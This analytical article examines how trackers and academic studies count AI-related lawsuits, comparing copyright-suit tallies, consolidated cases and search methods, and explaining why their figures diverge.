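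Wins are hard to define. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books without permission. The judge ruled partly in Anthropic's favour on fair use in June 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies. Anthropic later agreed to settle with a class of authors for $1.5 billion. In *Millette v. NVIDIA*, a proposed class action over YouTube videos, the plaintiffs dropped the case. Each case counts as one lawsuit, despite their different outcomes. A single case can also have several outcomes. By late August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World had marked record companies' suit against Uncharted Labs, an AI music company, as two-thirds settled.

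### What can move the count

DAIL depends on what its editors hear about, and they are unlikely to miss a copyright suit by a famous newspaper. Barcott pointed out that suits over wrongful arrests, or over refusals of housing and jobs, get far less media attention. DAIL probably omits more of those suits, which would make copyright look like a bigger share of AI litigation than it is.

According to GW Today, Brauneis's students help enter the data, so additions may slow between terms and then jump when someone works through the backlog. A graph of entries by the date the editors added them would partly reflect the university calendar.

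The law also determines which harms can become lawsuits. An Illinois statute lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without permission. Someone in a state without such a law may suffer the same loss of privacy and have no claim. Yu and Hutson found 25 federal opinions about biometric technologies such as facial recognition. Of these, 23 involved privacy, and the Illinois statute came up repeatedly.

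Discrimination is often harder to litigate. To show that a government algorithm violates the constitutional right to equal protection, a plaintiff must prove that the discrimination was intentional. Yu and Hutson note that this is difficult when the plaintiff can't see how the system works. They make the same argument about Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, but overstate it, because Title VII also lets workers challenge practices that have a discriminatory effect without proving intent.

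Private settlements and arbitration also keep disputes out of DAIL. If a chatbot company adds an arbitration clause to its terms of service, DAIL may add fewer cases about the company's product the next year, even if the product is just as dangerous.

### Forty copyright suits or ninety?

In March 2026, Dempsey reported that DAIL had about 40 cases over the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI. On 10 March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 90 copyright suits against AI companies. The trackers might cover different kinds of suit, count the same suits differently, or be out of date by different amounts.

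Differences in scope explain some of the gap, because the website's list includes suits that aren't about training generative AI. Google and Reddit have each sued SerpApi over data scraping. Record companies and publishers have brought two suits against Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Brave, which makes a web browser, asked a court to declare that it was not infringing News Corp.'s copyright and then dropped the case. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the AI was a legal search tool that didn't generate text.

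Without those six suits, the website's total is 84. Four more suits, by publishers against Perplexity, are borderline because they are largely about an "answer engine" that copies articles to answer users' questions. Leaving them out too gives 80, still twice DAIL's figure. Reading every complaint would probably remove a few more.

Different counting units could explain the rest, at least in theory. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts every suit separately, even if a court later consolidates it with others. For example, it counts three suits by authors against Apple over training on pirated books, although the court has combined them. If each DAIL entry covered two suits on average, 40 entries would cover 80 suits.

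GW doesn't say how it counts consolidated cases, but the little evidence available suggests that it lists at least some of the suits separately. DAIL has separate entries for two lawsuits over Cigna's automated denials. An anonymous analysis of OpenAI cases on The AI Beacon, which used DAIL's data, named four ChatGPT suits individually in about April 2026. By then, according to the law firm Jones Walker, California had coordinated roughly a dozen ChatGPT suits into one proceeding. Some of the four were probably part of it, although the analyst, rather than DAIL, might have separated them.

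The remaining explanation is delay. The website's total was growing quickly, so a difference of a few months between the two counts would matter a great deal. The table shows the website's running total, with the last two figures from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) and *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026).

| Date | US copyright suits on the website's list |
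|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 46 |
| 16 September 2025 | 51 |
| 5 December 2025 | 65 |
| 7 February 2026 | 80 |
| 10 March 2026 | 90 |
| 27 March 2026 | 97 |
| 31 August 2026 | 139 |

Dempsey's figure of 40 may be a few months older than its March publication date. If it dates from early December, it should be compared with the 65 suits on the website's list by then. Those 65 include seven of the ten suits that may fall outside DAIL's category. Removing the seven leaves 58, about 18 more than Dempsey's figure. Consolidated cases and cases the editors hadn't yet found could easily account for the difference.

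Delay alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The website already listed 46 suits in June 2025, so if it did, the count of 40 would have to be more than eight months old. The trackers also differ in scope, and the website counts consolidated cases separately. The evidence doesn't show how DAIL counts consolidated cases, how old the figure of 40 was, or how many suits the editors had missed.

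The website's total has its own limits as a measure of harm. It tripled between June 2025 and August 2026, but AI companies didn't necessarily copy three times as much. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* gave other authors a good reason to sue over copying that had already happened. The list also includes suits that the plaintiffs dropped, such as *Youngblood v. NVIDIA*, which was added on 7 February 2026, four days after its voluntary dismissal.

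### One event, one entry or eight?

The eight coordinated state suits against OpenAI in October 2026 could add one entry or eight to DAIL. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia used the same counsel but sued in eight different state courts. They mainly accused the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products.

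Private plaintiffs filed another five complaints against OpenAI that week. Four were from individuals in San Francisco, whose lawyers expect the suits to join California's existing coordinated proceeding. The fifth was a proposed federal class action over children's data. The number of new entries from these 13 complaints depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | New entries |
|---|---|
| One entry for each complaint | 13 |
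| One entry for each court proceeding | 9 |
| One entry for each coordinated group of suits | 2 |

Under the last two rules, the four San Francisco suits add nothing to the count, because they would go under an entry for the existing proceeding. The last rule also combines the eight state suits into one.

Separate entries for the states make sense for a lawyer, because the claims aren't identical and the eight courts could reach different results. Montana's suit, for instance, includes claims under the state's privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But someone using DAIL to estimate how much harm AI does would be counting much the same conduct eight times, or nine with the suit Florida filed in June over similar concerns.

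In the San Francisco suits, by contrast, each plaintiff alleges a separate injury, so a single entry for the coordinated proceeding would leave most of them uncounted. A class action can leave far more people uncounted, since one suit may represent thousands.

One violent incident can produce two lawsuits. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), a man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. His estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate had a case in state court. In April 2026 a judge allowed the federal suit to continue alongside the state one.

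A judge can also increase the count by splitting a lawsuit, even if no one alleges anything new. In June 2026, Currier (2026) quoted a Bloomberg Law report about authors who had sued Anthropic, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI together for using the same library of pirated books. The judge ruled that sharing a source was not enough to keep the companies in one suit. The case against Anthropic continued and the claims against the others became five separate actions, which turned one lawsuit into six.

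Whether DAIL lists the October suits against OpenAI is unconfirmed. GW has not published a list of recent additions, so checking would mean searching the live database for each complaint. Even if it includes them all, their number alone would be weak evidence of how common the alleged harms are.

### Why two studies got different results

Two studies of other collections show how much the numbers depend on how researchers find and sort cases. Yu and Hutson studied federal court opinions, while Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025), in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, used Westlaw to study cases from federal and state courts.

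| | Yu and Hutson | Raghupathi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "Artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" | The same terms, plus "algorithm", "automated decision" and others |
| Final collection | 559 opinions | 347 cases |
| Largest category | AI use in legal proceedings: 217 (39%) | Data breaches and security: 116 (33%) |
| Intellectual property | 135 (24%) | 61 (18%) |
| Discrimination or bias | 22 (4%) | 19 (5%) |

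The percentages for Yu and Hutson are shares of all 559 opinions. Their own summary table uses a base of 469 and puts AI use in legal proceedings at 27%, but their counts for the seven topics add up to 559.

The largest category in each study has no direct equivalent in the other. Yu and Hutson's largest is legal proceedings, with 217 opinions, most of which involve someone submitting documents written with AI, such as a plaintiff's response to a motion. Raghupathi and colleagues had no such category in their main classification, and they removed cases that mentioned AI only in passing. Their largest category was data breaches. Yu and Hutson's closest category, data protection, contains 43 opinions, many of them about companies collecting or using personal data without permission.

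The search terms probably contributed to the difference. Yu and Hutson required their search term to appear in the first ten pages of an opinion, and acknowledge that they may have missed cases where judges wrote "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead. The wider Westlaw search could find those cases, but it could also bring in suits that have little to do with AI, such as a complaint about stolen customer data that mentions an encryption algorithm. Raghupathi and colleagues screened out 62 irrelevant documents and interpret the 116 remaining data breach cases as a sign that AI's need for data creates security risks.

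One result gives some reason to doubt that interpretation. Besides sorting the cases by hand, Raghupathi and colleagues used two programs that group documents by the words they contain, and neither produced a distinct topic for data breaches. The researchers attribute this to the many different legal forms these cases took, but it may also be that AI was not what the cases had in common.

Their results for government AI differ even more. One program put 76 of the 347 cases in a topic about government transparency, which included requests for public records on government AI systems. The hand-sorted category for government AI had six of the same 347 cases.

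The studies also counted different things. Raghupathi and colleagues removed 252 duplicate or near-duplicate records, including appeals and parallel state and federal cases, which reduced their collection by about 40%. Yu and Hutson counted opinions, and a long lawsuit can produce several. The two suits over the murder-suicide might count as one case under the first approach, but under the second they could count as none until a federal judge writes an opinion, and then perhaps as three or four.

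Both studies found few cases about discrimination. Yu and Hutson compared their results with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported AI harms and failures. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups accounted for 14.88% of its incidents (147) but 3.9% of the court opinions (22 of 559). Yu and Hutson conclude that courts deal with only part of the harm AI causes.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two percentages are a poor measure of how much courts miss. The 217 opinions about legal proceedings make every other topic's share smaller. Without them, discrimination's share rises to 6.4%, though the number of cases is still 22. Incident databases are also biased, since they rely heavily on news coverage. A single researcher matched the incident categories to the court topics, and they often didn't fit. For example, 135 opinions were about intellectual property, but the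 closest incident category had only two incidents.

Some discrimination cases may also be counted under other labels. Raghupathi and colleagues had separate categories for employment (33 cases) and criminal justice (37). A case could have more than one label, and the nine category totals add up to 383, but a suit over a biased hiring tool might still appear only under employment.

DAIL's percentages can mislead in the same way. If the editors added 100 suits about chatbots to the 260 entries, the share about copyright and AI training would fall from about 15% to 11%, even though the number of those cases had stayed the same.

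### The case for counting complaints

Despite these problems, complaints show some disputes much earlier than opinions do, so a researcher who used opinions alone would see much less of what is happening in the courts. By late April 2026, Yu and Hutson had found only 44 federal opinions about generative AI, excluding those about its use in legal proceedings. ChatGPT Is Eating the World had already counted 97 copyright suits by 27 March, and copyright is only one of the subjects people sue over.

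DAIL can also include suits that end early, such as *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, which settled, and *Millette v. Google*, which the plaintiffs dropped. And it can include the eight state-court suits against OpenAI, which a search of federal opinions would miss.

The disadvantage is that the accusations in a complaint may fail. In *Anders v. Stability AI*, for instance, the judge granted a motion to dismiss. Until the editors update an entry after such a ruling, a reader could easily mistake a failed claim for one that is still pending.

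DAIL also seems to lack a search method that outsiders can repeat, since the GW Ethical Tech Initiative doesn't describe one on the front page. Yu and Hutson's search has gaps too, but another researcher can run it again next year with the same terms and compare the results. If DAIL's total rises by 50, nobody outside GW can tell how many of the added cases are new lawsuits and how many are old ones that students have just found.

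Commercial trackers don't necessarily solve this problem. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) describes the consulting firm's AI Disputes Monitor as a "proprietary dashboard". The monitor recorded 42 new AI-related lawsuits from April to June 2026, up 35% on the previous quarter, and its total reportedly reached 468 disputes at the end of September. That total is the firm's own figure, and it isn't directly comparable with DAIL's 260 from March because the dates differ and the two may count cases differently.

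The monitor's main message also changed between July, when the firm emphasized copyright, and October, when J.S. Held (2026) announced that AI litigation was shifting from how systems are built to how they behave. This may well reflect a real change, since suits over chatbots were increasing. Sceptical readers can at least open DAIL's entries for free and check the dockets.
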